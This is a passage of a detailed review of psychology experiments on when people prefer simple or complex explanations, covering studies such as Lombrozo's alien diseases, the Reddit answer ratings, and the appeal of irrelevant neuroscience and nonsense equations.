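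People may not report their own beliefs accurately, so in the second study another 233 people each received the priors and likelihoods that one person in the first study had estimated. The adjusted preference for the single disease fell from 28 points to 13 in ratings of probability and from 28 to 24 in ratings of satisfaction, though the smaller drop may be due to chance. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo conclude that people rely on simplicity more when the probability is hard to work out, and that they also find simple explanations satisfying for other reasons. The evidence that the two kinds of rating changed by different amounts is weak (p = 0.049), but there is better evidence that people treat them differently. In the second study, a prior 10 points higher raised an explanation's probability rating by about 5 points and its satisfaction rating by only about 2.

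The leftover points do not measure how wrong people were, because the regression gives the prior and the likelihood fixed weights and adds them, whereas Bayes' theorem multiplies them. Applied to the average estimates, the theorem gives odds of about 1.8 to 1 for the single disease. If the two explanations were the only possibilities, that would mean 64% against 36%, a gap of 28 points. The probability ratings were 35 points apart in the first study and 21 in the second. Averages are a rough guide because each person had different numbers, but they leave it unclear whether people who had the figures in front of them favoured the single disease too much.

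The lower likelihood for the pair may also follow from ordinary probability. If each disease produces its effects 81% of the time and two diseases act independently, both symptoms appear 0.81 × 0.81, or 66%, of the time, which is what participants estimated. Johnson and colleagues had instead found that people gave complex explanations the higher likelihood. In a supplementary study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to what the wording implied about whether the symptoms occur independently.

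A follow-up, *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, challenges more of the original interpretation. It found no bias towards simplicity in people's priors. Instead, people made mathematical errors that favoured the complex explanation. The 2022 figures may reflect the same errors. If each disease independently affects 33% of aliens, two of them should occur together in 11%, or about 18% after allowing for how much the estimates varied between people, but participants said 23%. The follow-up sometimes found a bias towards simplicity in posteriors, but it disappeared when the experimenters described the complex explanation more accessibly, or when participants had seen several similar problems. Neither change altered the number of causes, so people may prefer explanations that are easy to process rather than explanations with few causes.

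### Causes that are absent

Another account concerns what people take an explanation to include. Suppose an antique clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems, or worn gears could have caused one and a winding malfunction the other. Like "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome", an explanation that names only the spring-plugs can be read as leaving open whether the clock has the other faults too, or as ruling them out. In *Inside Ockham's Razor* (2025), Vrantsidis and Lombrozo call an explanation "agnostic" on the first reading and "atheist" on the second, following the philosopher Elliott Sober.

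Which explanation is more probable can depend on the interpretation. One example is a set of 1,000 clocks in which the three faults occur independently and always cause their problems.

| Each fault affects | Clocks with misplaced spring-plugs | Clocks with both other faults | Clocks with misplaced spring-plugs only | Clocks with the other two faults only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of clocks | 200 | 40 | 128 | 32 |
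| 80% of clocks | 800 | 640 | 32 | 128 |

When the faults are rare, both readings favour the spring-plugs, by 5 to 1 on the silent reading and 4 to 1 on the exclusive reading. When the faults are common, the silent reading still favours the spring-plugs by 5 to 4, but the exclusive reading favours the pair by 4 to 1. The readings differ because 512 of the clocks have all three faults, and they count towards both explanations on the silent reading. Another 256 have misplaced spring-plugs and one other fault. Only 32 have misplaced spring-plugs alone, because few clocks are free of both other faults. In general, if each fault has probability p, the silent odds for the single cause are 1/p, which is always more than 1. The exclusive odds drop below 1 once p passes one half, as in Lombrozo's footnote about diseases.

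Vrantsidis and Lombrozo used these percentages to test which reading people rely on. In three studies with 982 participants, they stated every option in exclusive form, such as "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)". Participants rated which option was more likely on an 11-point scale, which the analysis scored from 5 for the single cause to −5 for the pair. Anyone who takes the absent causes into account should favour the single cause at 20% as strongly as the pair at 80%.

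| Study and version | Average rating, causes at 20% | Average rating, causes at 80% | Favoured the single cause at both rates | Switched to the pair at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clocks and similar problems | 1.84 | 1.13 | 43% | 14% |
| 2. Extra causes would change nothing | 3.01 | 1.67 | 63% | 16% |
| 2. Extra causes would change the outcome | 3.23 | 0.72 | 52% | 34% |
| 3. Machines on or off | 2.52 | −0.90 | 29% | 49% |
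| 3. Machines on high or low power | 2.19 | −1.89 | 19% | 55% |

Participants gave these ratings after learning what had happened. The paper's text reports the second study's averages under the wrong conditions, so they are assigned here according to the paper's regression coefficients.

In the first study, 43% of the 96 people whose answers allowed the comparison favoured the single cause at both fault rates, even though it was the less probable explanation when faults were common. Only 14% correctly switched explanations when the rate changed. The 43% excludes anyone who favoured the single cause only when faults were common, so if anything it understates the error. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo had not planned this breakdown, but the averages, which they had planned to compare, also favoured the single cause at the 80% fault rate. The result held in a supplementary study that asked participants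 how likely the clock was to have each of the eight combinations of present and absent faults. They could not have mistaken this for a question about which fault was most responsible.

The second study tested whether people pay more attention to absences that make a difference. In one problem, a factory has three machines that may have been refilled with oil, and participants choose between explaining the outcome by a refill of Machine A alone or by refills of both B and C. In one version, A takes both mineral and synthetic oil, B takes mineral and C takes synthetic, and participants explain why both oils have been used. Both would still have been used if all three machines had been refilled, so the absence of a refill makes no difference. In the other version, A takes four ounces, B and C take two each, and exactly four ounces have been used. Here the absence matters, because refilling all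 three would have used eight ounces. Twice as many people switched to the pair of causes when refills were common in versions like the second as in versions like the first, but about half still favoured the single cause whether refills were rare or common. When participants explained the outcome in their own words, they mentioned an absence in 23% of explanations where it mattered and in 4% where it did not. One participant called the complex explanation less likely because it needed "two separate events as opposed to one single event", apparently not counting a machine that nobody refilled as an event.

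The third study tested what happens when the absence of a cause has its own label and effect. In one version of the factory problem, each machine was either on or off. In the other, each machine was in high-power or low-power mode, and low-power mode used a little electricity. In the version with two power modes, people favoured the pair of causes at 80% about as strongly as they favoured the single cause at 20%, which was correct given the odds.

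That result is less decisive than it looks, because when every machine is in one mode or the other, both explanations cite three causes and neither is simpler. The preference may have disappeared because participants took the absences into account, or because there was no simpler explanation to prefer. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo acknowledge that a preference for explanations that are easier to process would not have applied in this version either. Replacing "off" with "low power" was also expected to matter more when causes were common than when they were rare, but it reliably did so only for priors, not for posteriors.

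Neglect of absences cannot explain all the results of the earlier experiments. At most, it should make people judge as if they were using the silent reading. Lombrozo had already calculated the odds under that reading, and people still favoured the single disease more than those odds justified. The diamond problem from Pacer and Lombrozo is even harder to reconcile with neglect of absences. Most people chose the explanation with Hummel's disease over a rival that ruled Hummel's out, but anyone who ignored the absence of Hummel's should have found the rival at least as probable.

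### Doing more with less

The third account starts from the fact that people also like short ways of getting things done. Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison of the University of Waterloo tested it in *Doing things efficiently*, published in *Cognitive Psychology* in November 2024. They ran seven preregistered experiments with 2,820 people, according to the abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions*.

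In *BRAIN LESSONS*, an article for trial lawyers, Rost quotes a problem from the first experiment. Gozo flies are usually grey, but they turn purple if they eat both alion and balion, or if they eat calion. Some participants chose the most appealing explanation for why a certain fly is purple, and others chose the most appealing way to turn one purple. In tasks like this, which gave no statistics, people preferred the simple option for both purposes.

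Neither of the other two accounts predicts the preference about methods. Someone about to feed a fly does not have to guess what it has already eaten, so how rarely flies eat both alion and balion by chance doesn't matter. She has other reasons to prefer calion, since feeding a fly one mineral is less work and leaves less to go wrong. Sehl and colleagues think people bring the same attitude to explanations. If the goal is to say what caused something, an explanation with fewer causes is more efficient. Pacer and Lombrozo had a different kind of efficiency in mind, namely that simple explanations are economical to represent and communicate.

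Other experiments in the series gave participants statistics, for example that tulver rocks turn purple 90% of the time after exposure to ancon, rough 90% of the time after exposure to bancon, and both purple and rough 65% of the time after exposure to cancon. With such statistics, the preference for simple causes often shrank and reversed, for both explanations and methods. Rost reports that participants became more likely to choose the complex option when it worked 80% or 90% of the time and the simple one only 65%.

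Choosing the pair makes sense for someone who wants to make a rock purple and rough, because using both ancon and bancon succeeds 81% of the time if they act independently. It makes less sense as an explanation of a rock that is already purple and rough, because the pair's slightly better fit must outweigh the lower chance that the rock had both exposures. If the three exposures are independent and equally common, and the rock had only those that the explanation names, the pair is the more probable explanation only if each exposure occurs in more than about 45% of rocks. Participants chose what they found appealing, so those who chose the pair did not necessarily misjudge its probability. But people who evaluate explanations as they evaluate methods of producing an effect could easily give too much weight to how reliably a cause works.

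The main evidence for the efficiency account is that people show similar preferences when explaining an outcome and when choosing how to produce one, but similar preferences can have different origins. People might prefer Calion as an explanation because coincidences are rare, and as a method because it takes less effort. Both preferences moved in the same direction when participants saw statistics, which supports the account, though learning that a cause is more reliable is a good reason to change one's mind in either case. Sehl also says that people found common causes more appealing for both purposes. This is stronger evidence, because how common a cause is matters a great deal when explaining an outcome but very little when producing one, unless people assume that common things are easier to get.

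### Telling the accounts apart

None of these experiments tests all three accounts against each other, and more than one could be true. The accounts make different predictions about what happens when people know the probabilities. If people count causes only because they are unsure of the probability, the preference should disappear once they know it. If they neglect absences, the preference can remain even when they know how common every cause is, as it did with the clocks. If they value efficiency, the preference should depend on whether they are asked what is probable or what is appealing. It should also extend to choices about methods, which don't involve inferring anything about the past.

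*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* comes closest to a direct comparison. In its two studies, 766 people judged whether one cause or two was more likely, aiming to be either accurate or efficient, and reported what information they had relied on. They used simplicity more when aiming for accuracy, and generally combined it with what they knew about the probabilities. Relying on simplicity was associated with slower and more accurate judgements. This supports the idea that people treat simplicity as evidence, and counts against the idea that they use it to save time. The studies do not test Sehl and colleagues' proposal, which concerns how efficient the explanation itself is, because they varied only how efficiently people tried to judge it. The link with accuracy must also depend on the problems used, since relying on simplicity can only help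 where the simpler explanation is usually right.

Each account also suggests a different way to correct the error. If people use simplicity to fill gaps in what they know, the best remedy is to tell them how often the two causes occur together, which worked well in Lombrozo's final experiment. When nobody knows that figure, warning people against simple explanations could make their judgements worse, because a single cause is often more probable than two.

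If people go wrong by ignoring the absence of causes, they need to think about how likely each absence is. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest asking jurors separately about the chance that the defendant did not commit the crime and the chance that someone else did. They note that explanations offered in a dispute are often exclusive, because each side asserts its own cause and denies the other's. In Neuroscience News' *Human Mind Prefers Simple Explanations Over Complex Truths* (2025), Vrantsidis advises more broadly that people explicitly consider whether several factors might be at work. This should help most when the causes are common. In a poor region, for example, bad schools and unaffordable housing may each affect most people, so an explanation of someone's poverty that cites only one and rules out the other is probably wrong. When causes are rare, ignoring absences does little harm,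 because considering them usually favours the same explanation.

If the efficiency account is right, people who pick the shorter explanation may not hold a mistaken belief. It would help to ask them which explanation is most likely rather than which is best, and to tell them how common and how reliable the causes are. If people mainly prefer whatever is easier to process, as the follow-up to the 2022 paper suggests, the remedy is to write the complex explanation more clearly, though this would also make a false complex explanation more convincing.

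## Ratings of everyday explanations

People judge explanations written by others more often than they face tasks like deciding whether an alien has one disease or two. In 2017, Jeffrey Zemla, Steven Sloman, Christos Bechlivanidis and David Lagnado studied how readers rate explanations that people had written for each other online. They expected readers to give complex explanations lower ratings, as Ockham's razor suggests, but readers rated them higher.

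### Twenty-four answers from Reddit

The explanations came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain answers and vote on the replies. Zemla and colleagues picked eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy, each with three answers that named different causes or offered different evidence. One question was why college tuition has risen, and another was why doctors sometimes catch Ebola from their patients despite their training, according to a commentary from the Psychonomic Society.

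Each of 235 Americans read one answer and rated on a seven-point scale whether it was a "good explanation". They then rated it on 20 other attributes, such as how complex it was and whether they thought it was true. Each answer had about ten readers. The analysis used the average scores for the 24 answers and accounted for three answers sharing each question. The table shows how strongly some features correlated with quality, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

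| Feature of the answer | Correlation with rated quality |
|---|---|
| How well its parts fit together | .82 |
| How well written it seemed | .79 |
| Number of root causes | .64 |
| Number of words | .60 |
| How complex it seemed | .49 |
| How well it fitted what the reader already knew | .47 |
| Average number of steps from root cause to outcome | .08 |
| Gaps in the explanation | −.65 |

A correlation of .49 means that judged complexity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in quality. This is one of the weaker results. Zemla and colleagues tested 20 ratings, and only six still reliably predicted quality after a strict correction for testing so many. Complexity was not one of the six, though the researchers thought the correction was too severe.

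The counts of causes and words are better evidence. Zemla and colleagues drew a causal diagram of each answer to get its root count. People in Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments preferred explanations with a low root count, but here quality ratings rose with the root count, even after the researchers controlled for how much each answer explained (R = .63). Zemla and colleagues agreed on the diagrams among themselves and admit that the process was somewhat subjective, since a sentence about rising costs could count as one cause or three.

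Longer answers also got higher marks. When the researchers analysed length and root causes together, both were reliably correlated with the marks, at .52 and .51. But readers also rated longer answers as better written. When the researchers added ratings of the writing to the analysis, the correlation fell to .26 for length and .43 for root causes, and only the correlation for writing quality, .44, was reliable. Twenty-four answers are too few to separate the effects of three features that tend to occur together. Someone who knows more about tuition fees may well name more causes, write more and write better.

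Difficult prose by itself doesn't seem to have raised readers' ratings of explanations. Readers considered answers with longer, rarer words and a higher reading grade better written, but none of these measures reliably predicted the quality of the explanation. Apparent expertise did predict quality, and readers were more likely to think an expert had written a complex answer (R = .55), so complexity might raise ratings by making the writer seem knowledgeable. Zemla and colleagues tested this directly, but the result was not statistically significant (p = .088). In a combined analysis, apparent expertise, length and root causes all predicted quality, and adding judged complexity did not improve the prediction.

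The findings on coherence may matter more than those on complexity to someone judging an unfamiliar subject. Readers gave more weight to whether the parts of an answer fitted together than to whether it fitted what they knew, and fit with prior knowledge made no reliable difference once the researchers controlled for coherence. This could mislead readers, because a careful liar can make a false answer coherent. Readers also gave higher marks to answers they believed, so they did not treat quality as separate from truth, but the researchers did not compare the ratings with the answers' actual accuracy.

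### Joining two answers

The Reddit answers differed in many ways, so Zemla and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they set the number of causes themselves. For each of six questions, they prepared two answers, A and B, which cited entirely different causes and were about equally long and detailed. They combined these to make a third answer, AB. One question was why China's population was still growing despite the one-child policy. Answer A said that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people. Answer B said that Chinese people were living longer and that wealthy couples could afford the fine for having another child.

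Ninety people took part. Each saw one of the three answers to every question, so 30 people rated each answer. On all six questions, the joined answer (AB) scored higher than the average of A and B. This is an easy test to pass, because if A is good and B is poor, AB can beat the average just by being about as good as A. AB also scored higher than the better of the two answers on all six questions, which is a harder test, but the difference was reliable on only three. It was nearly reliable on a question about ships (p = .07) and could easily have been chance on questions about plague (p = .3) and vaccines (p = .77). Still, if adding the weaker answer made no difference, AB would score higher on all six questions at most about once in 64 tries.

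Seventy-five of the 90 participants rated the joined answers higher on average than the single ones. No one saw two answers to the same question, so each person rated joined and single answers to different questions, such as a joined answer about China and a single answer about vaccines. The researchers rotated the answers among participants, which should even out differences between the questions across the group.

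Zemla and colleagues also tested whether an answer can have too many causes. Before reading, participants said how many reasons a good answer to the question should include, and afterwards they rated how many the answer had given. Most of the joined answers gave more reasons than people had said they wanted, but no joined answer scored lower than either of its parts. However, each joined answer combined only two short ones, so the experiment could not have detected whether readers might lose patience with an answer that gives, for example, ten causes.

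It also does not show that readers gave higher ratings because of the additional causes. The researchers describe the joined answers as differing only in the number of mechanisms, but joining two answers of similar length also roughly doubles the length, and readers rated AB as more detailed on every question. To separate the effect of causes from the effect of length, the researchers would have needed an answer as long as AB that cited only the causes in A. Experiments that pad explanations with uninformative detail come closer to that comparison.

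We also learn little from this design about how people choose between a true answer and a false one. Answers A and B were compatible, and AB contained both. An alien doctor who chooses the pair of diseases passes over the single disease, but a reader who gives AB a six may only think that A left something out. The experimenters would have had to show her a long answer and a short one that contradicted it to learn whether she would believe the long one.

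Zemla and colleagues consider one of the causes in their materials false. An answer attributed China's growth partly to a falling death rate, but World Bank figures showed that the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. The combined answer about China was still rated higher than its parts. The researchers take this as a sign that explanations can lead people to endorse false causes.

The example is weaker than it looks because the World Bank figure is the crude death rate, or deaths per thousand people, which can rise in an ageing population even while people live longer. Longer lives would still have added to the population, so readers who accepted that part of the answer were not necessarily wrong. They also had no figures to check it against. A better test would put an obviously false claim in one of two otherwise similar answers and see whether readers rated that answer lower.

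### Making the outcome seem inevitable

Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want to feel an explanation fully accounts for what happened. Each additional cause usually makes the outcome more probable, until it seems inevitable. For example, if each cause independently produces the outcome 60% of the time, two causes together produce it 84% of the time and three about 94%.

In Bayesian terms, readers would be responding to the likelihood and neglecting the prior. If each of those causes had an even chance of being present, all three would be present together one time in eight. Adding causes therefore makes the list more convincing as an account of why the outcome had to happen, but less likely to be right in every part. For this reason, Zemla and colleagues doubt that their participants were rating how likely the explanation was to be true. They suggest that people may assume a cause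 is real when they are not asked whether it is.

This would also explain why Lombrozo (2007) found the opposite preference, since her diseases always caused their symptoms. If the account is right, people should stop preferring complex explanations when the simpler ones make the outcome just as probable. The 2017 experiments did not test this prediction, because nobody rated how probable the outcome would be if the explanation were true.

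A commentator for the Psychonomic Society offers a different reason. People may have learned that events like these usually have many causes, so an answer that gives only one looks wrong or at least incomplete. The participants' expectations fit this. When asked before reading how many reasons to include, they gave average answers from 3.8 to 5.7 out of 7, depending on the question. Zemla and colleagues also grant that single-cause answers may have seemed too simplistic.

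However, joined answers did well even when they gave more causes than people had expected. How far an answer exceeded expectations also predicted its quality somewhat better than the number of causes did, though neither effect was statistically significant (p = .07 and .31). But the comparison with expectations subtracts one rating from another, and the two scales were worded differently. The highest rating on the first scale meant that a good answer "would appeal to many reasons or mechanisms", while the highest on the second meant "a lot of mechanisms". The same score may not mean the same thing on both scales, so it's hard to tell which answers exceeded expectations.

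The two accounts disagree about events that people think have one cause. A second cause should not improve the explanation if people judge it by their experience, but it should if they want the outcome to seem inevitable and the first cause might have failed to produce it. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* develops the idea that people want explanations to be roughly as complex as the event.

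People may also prefer explanations that name just enough causes to produce the outcome. Wang and Zhu (2019), in *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, tested this by asking 80 Chinese students about an unmanned sailboat. Half of the students read that the current alone had carried the boat to one location, and that on another occasion the current and a wind had carried it to a second location. They had to explain why it reached the second location. The other half read only about the occasion with the wind.

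| What the student chose | Read about both occasions | Read only about the wind and current |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 6 (15%) | 0 |
| Wind and current | 30 (75%) | 31 (77.5%) |
| Wind, current and sailboat | 4 (10%) | 9 (22.5%) |

Most students named both the wind and the current. Only the wind differed between the two occasions, so a student looking for what made the difference would have named the wind alone. Nobody chose the current or the sailboat alone, and few added the boat to the two forces. Wang and Zhu take this last result as evidence against Zemla and colleagues, because a preference for complexity should have led people to choose the longest list.

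That objection counts against a preference for complexity as such, but not against the inevitability account. Wang and Zhu don't consider the boat a cause of its own movement, so naming it would not make the outcome more certain. To distinguish the two accounts, they would have needed to offer a third genuine cause when two were already sufficient. Their own position, that people look for a sufficient explanation, is close to what Zemla and colleagues proposed.

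In a second experiment, Wang and Zhu gave another 80 students eight everyday problems. In one, tofu does not break a piece of glass but a stone does, and students could blame the stone, the glass or both. Most students again preferred joint explanations. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people had mostly explained why wood floats on water by citing the wood, but they had to choose between the wood and the water, so their answers may not show that they preferred a single cause.

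These problems also remove the main reason for preferring fewer causes. Nobody doubts that the wind blew or that there was a current, so an explanation can name both without risk of including a cause that was absent. In the Zorg experiments, by contrast, the alien might not have had the extra diseases. A reader of a Reddit answer is between these cases, because she doesn't know whether every cause listed is real but has no reason from the question to doubt it.

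The number of effects to be explained may also matter. Treda has two symptoms, while the tuition question is about one trend. In an experiment in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They favoured the simple one most strongly when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, as on Zorg. The preference was modest when there was a single effect and the two causes were together sufficient to produce it, and it reversed in a third arrangement.

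### Causes and the steps between them

Zemla and colleagues (2017) used "mechanism" to mean a separate route to the outcome, rather than the steps between a cause and its effect. The Reddit answers gave mixed evidence on whether readers want those steps. Readers gave lower ratings to answers that seemed to have gaps, which suggests they want the steps, but answers with more steps between the root causes and the outcome were not rated higher (R = .08). A longer chain may not have fewer gaps, because each new step also needs an explanation of how it leads to the next.

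Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments for *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations* and found that mechanisms are one of the things that weaken people's preference for explanations with fewer causes. If two explanations only name causes, people can judge little more than which is more likely to be correct, but descriptions of how each cause works also let them judge how well they understand what happened. An explanation with more causes has more causal relations to describe, so it can include more of this information and give the reader a greater sense of understanding.

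This offers a second way to reconcile the Reddit ratings with the alien disease results. Lombrozo told her participants which symptoms each disease causes, but not how, so they had nothing to understand and could only judge how many diseases Treda was likely to have. If this account is right, describing what each disease does to a minttel should make the two-disease explanation more attractive, even if the odds stay the same. Under Zemla's earlier proposal, the description should make no difference as long as the diseases always cause their symptoms, because it cannot make the symptoms any more likely. The 2023 paper therefore adds a reason for liking complex explanations that does not depend on how probable they make the outcome.

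Experiments comparing explanations with plain claims about causes also suggest that mechanisms have a special role in explanation. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (2022) reports five of these experiments, with 1,730 participants. The researchers illustrate the difference with the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, who noticed that about 10% of women died of fever after giving birth in one Viennese clinic and less than 4% in another. This was good evidence that something about the first clinic caused the deaths, but he couldn't explain them until he found that doctors there went from autopsies to deliveries with matter from the corpses on their hands.

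In the first experiment, 492 people read about unlikely pairs of facts, such as raising twins and detecting an approaching tsunami early. The researchers varied how strongly the two facts went together, from not at all to always, and whether people read a detailed account of how one led to the other. Some participants rated how strong the causal relationship was, while others rated the explanation that some coastal residents detect tsunamis early "because they are raising twins". In a companion experiment, 480 people learned at most that some mechanism existed, not what it was.

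Across the series, both the statistics and the mechanism affected both kinds of rating, but ratings of explanations tended to depend more on the mechanism, and ratings of causal strength more on how often the two facts went together. The researchers think this is because a mechanism helps people predict what will happen in new situations. For example, to tell whether the women would be safer if the doctors wore sterile gloves, someone would need to know about the role of the doctors' hands, not just the death rates. In another experiment, mechanisms did support predictions about distant cases better than statistics did.

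A detailed mechanism also takes more words to describe, so these results could partly reflect length. But length alone would not explain why the same information mattered more for one kind of rating than the other, unless people value length more in explanations than in causal claims. A judge asked which answer explains an event better may therefore give more weight to a fluent account of the steps, and less to evidence about how often the cause and effect occur together, than a judge asked what caused the event. Focusing on the steps helps only if they are real, and the ratings did not require participants to check that.

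### The feeling of having learned something

A complex explanation may also satisfy people because it seems to teach them more. In *Motivated to learn*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) asked 184 adults to read answers from a children's reference book to questions such as why some stars explode. They rated how satisfying each answer was, how much they had learned from it, how much there was to learn from it and how simple or complex it seemed. In a second study, 396 adults rated answers from introductory textbooks.

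In the first study, people found answers less satisfying when they seemed simpler, as Zemla's readers had. But the effect disappeared when Liquin and Lombrozo controlled for the other ratings, and the best predictor of satisfaction was the rating of how much there was to learn from an answer. They suggest that by "complex" people may mostly mean "containing a lot of information". Perhaps people do prefer fewer causes, but the preference only shows when the longer explanation does not seem to teach them more.

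Liquin and Lombrozo note that studies in which participants rate complexity tend to find a preference for complex explanations, while studies that measure it from the structure of the explanation tend to find a preference for simple ones. The measure of complexity can't fully explain the difference, because Zemla and colleagues counted root causes from diagrams and still found that quality rose with the count. Their readers' ratings of whether they had learned something new did not reliably predict quality after correction for multiple tests, so the two sets of results differ on how much the feeling of learning matters.

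People's feeling that they have learned something is a poor guide to whether they have. In the second study, people who found an answer more satisfying did no better on four multiple-choice questions about it. In a third study, 320 people had to reproduce answers from memory, and they recalled the ones they had found more satisfying slightly better. In a fourth study, this result held only among the good explanations, not across all of them. Recall is also a lenient measure of learning, because a person can remember a false explanation perfectly.

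In the last of Liquin and Lombrozo's studies, 204 people took a sham test that supposedly identified the kinds of explanation they learned from best or found most satisfying. They then read ten explanations with labels that the researchers had assigned at random. They found explanations labelled "high learning" more satisfying than those labelled "low learning", by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Labels about satisfaction raised ratings of learning in the same way. So feeling that you have learned something can make an explanation more satisfying, and vice versa, and people may think a text is informative when it only looks that way.

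*Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, by Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh, starts from the observation that people prefer complex explanations for complex phenomena but make better choices when they get only the information they need. People who rate the fullest explanation highest may therefore be choosing more information than they can use well when making a decision.

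## Irrelevant detail that raises ratings

The Reddit answers that readers rated highest tended to be longer and name more causes. Readers may have liked them for what they explained or only because they looked thorough. Researchers can test which by adding material that explains nothing and checking whether ratings still rise. Most of these experiments add a statement about the brain to an explanation of how people think.

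### Brain scans and circular explanations

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by one of four explanations. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Both kinds came with or without irrelevant neuroscience.

Psychologists call one of these findings the curse of knowledge. People who know a fact that half the population knows tend to think that well over half know it. A good explanation is that they have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who doesn't. The circular explanation, paraphrased, is:

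> People do this because they are worse at judging what others know than what they know themselves.

With the neuroscience, it becomes:

> Brain scans show that people do this because of frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. They are worse at judging what others know than what they themselves know.

Neither version explains why people guess too high rather than too low. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the added neuroscience was mostly the description restated in terms of the brain.

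The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts, who rated how satisfying the explanations were from −3 to 3. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the circular ones. The original averages were 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for circular ones, according to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations but hardly changed the novices' ratings of good ones. It did not raise the experts' ratings of circular explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones. The experts probably differed from the novices in more than their knowledge of the brain, so other kinds of experience may have helped them resist the effect.

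According to a commentary in The Psychologist, the neuroscience may simply have hidden the circularity. The example makes this plausible. Without the neuroscience, "because" introduces the restatement, so a reader can notice that it gives no reason. When the neuroscience is added, "because" introduces the brain circuits instead, and the restatement follows as a further remark. The two versions therefore differ in what they present as the cause, as well as in whether they mention the brain.

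### Length and jargon

In the 2008 study, the explanations with neuroscience were always longer than those without it. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated length from neuroscience by writing long and short versions of both kinds of explanation. They padded the plain explanations with psychological wording that added nothing, and shortened the ones with neuroscience. Their methods section lists 381 students and online workers in this experiment, although the abstract gives 322.

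Length and neuroscience raised ratings by about the same amount. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, while explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. The evidence on length is less solid than these averages suggest, because length reliably raised ratings for only one of the four findings when the researchers analysed them separately. Women also rated long explanations higher than short ones (0.38 against −0.03), but men did not (0.27 against 0.33), and the researchers could not explain the difference.

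Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, also found that extra text does not always raise ratings. The college students they tested gave higher ratings to explanations with superfluous neuroscience, but not to those with superfluous social psychology. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins reply that material from another field may look irrelevant and lower the ratings, which would hide any benefit of length. Extra text may therefore raise ratings only when readers think it is relevant.

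In another experiment, Weisberg and colleagues found that technical vocabulary made no difference to ratings. Explanations with plain terms such as "brain scans" and explanations with technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe" both averaged about 0.29. Explanations without neuroscience averaged −0.03, but those ratings came from participants in the first experiment, so that comparison is less reliable than the one between plain and technical terms.

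### Other sciences and a meaningless equation

Neuroscience may appeal to people because it describes the mind in terms of something more basic. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested whether references to a more basic science have the same appeal in other fields. They ranked six fields from social science through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry down to physics, and added information from the next field down to explanations in each. For physics, they referred to smaller particles or more fundamental forces. The versions of each explanation differed in length by no more than four words.

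The 259 participants rated explanations that included information from a more basic science 1.26 on average, compared with 1.04 for the others. When each field was tested separately, the difference was reliable only for psychology and nearly reliable for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. In social science, explanations with added psychology were rated lower than those without it (0.90 against 1.13).

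Prestige does not explain this pattern. Participants considered neuroscience more rigorous, difficult and prestigious than biology, yet adding biology to neuroscience explanations seems to have raised ratings. They also ranked psychology above social science, but adding psychology to social science explanations did not raise ratings. A general preference for more basic sciences can't explain the social science result either. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people also dislike explanations at the level of persons.

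The experts who checked these materials agreed that the extra information explained nothing further, but one example raises doubts. Male anole lizards bob their heads more when another male is nearby because they are defending territory. The bad explanation is only that they are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The added sentence links aggressive behaviour to high testosterone, so a reader could infer that head-bobbing is aggressive, which is most of the correct answer.

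In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications. He added a sentence to one of them about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The addition could not have helped anyone understand the research, because the equation's symbols did not correspond to anything in either abstract.

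| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

Eriksson concludes that the equation did not impress people with degrees in science or medicine. The result for medicine is too uncertain to support this, because the 95% confidence interval for the 16 people in that group runs from about −5.5 to 11.5. General research experience didn't seem to reduce the equation's effect, since it impressed people who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. Training in mathematics may have reduced the effect, but Eriksson did not measure mathematical skill.

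### How large the effect is, and whether it replicates

A critic in Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* complained that nobody can say whether irrelevant material raised the 2008 ratings by a lot or a little. One way to judge is to compare that gain with the difference between good and bad explanations in the same experiment. All ratings in this table use a scale from −3 to 3.

| Experiment | Irrelevant material | Gain from adding it | Good explanations minus bad |
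|---|---|---|---|
| Length and neuroscience, 2015 | Longer text | 0.22 | 0.71 |
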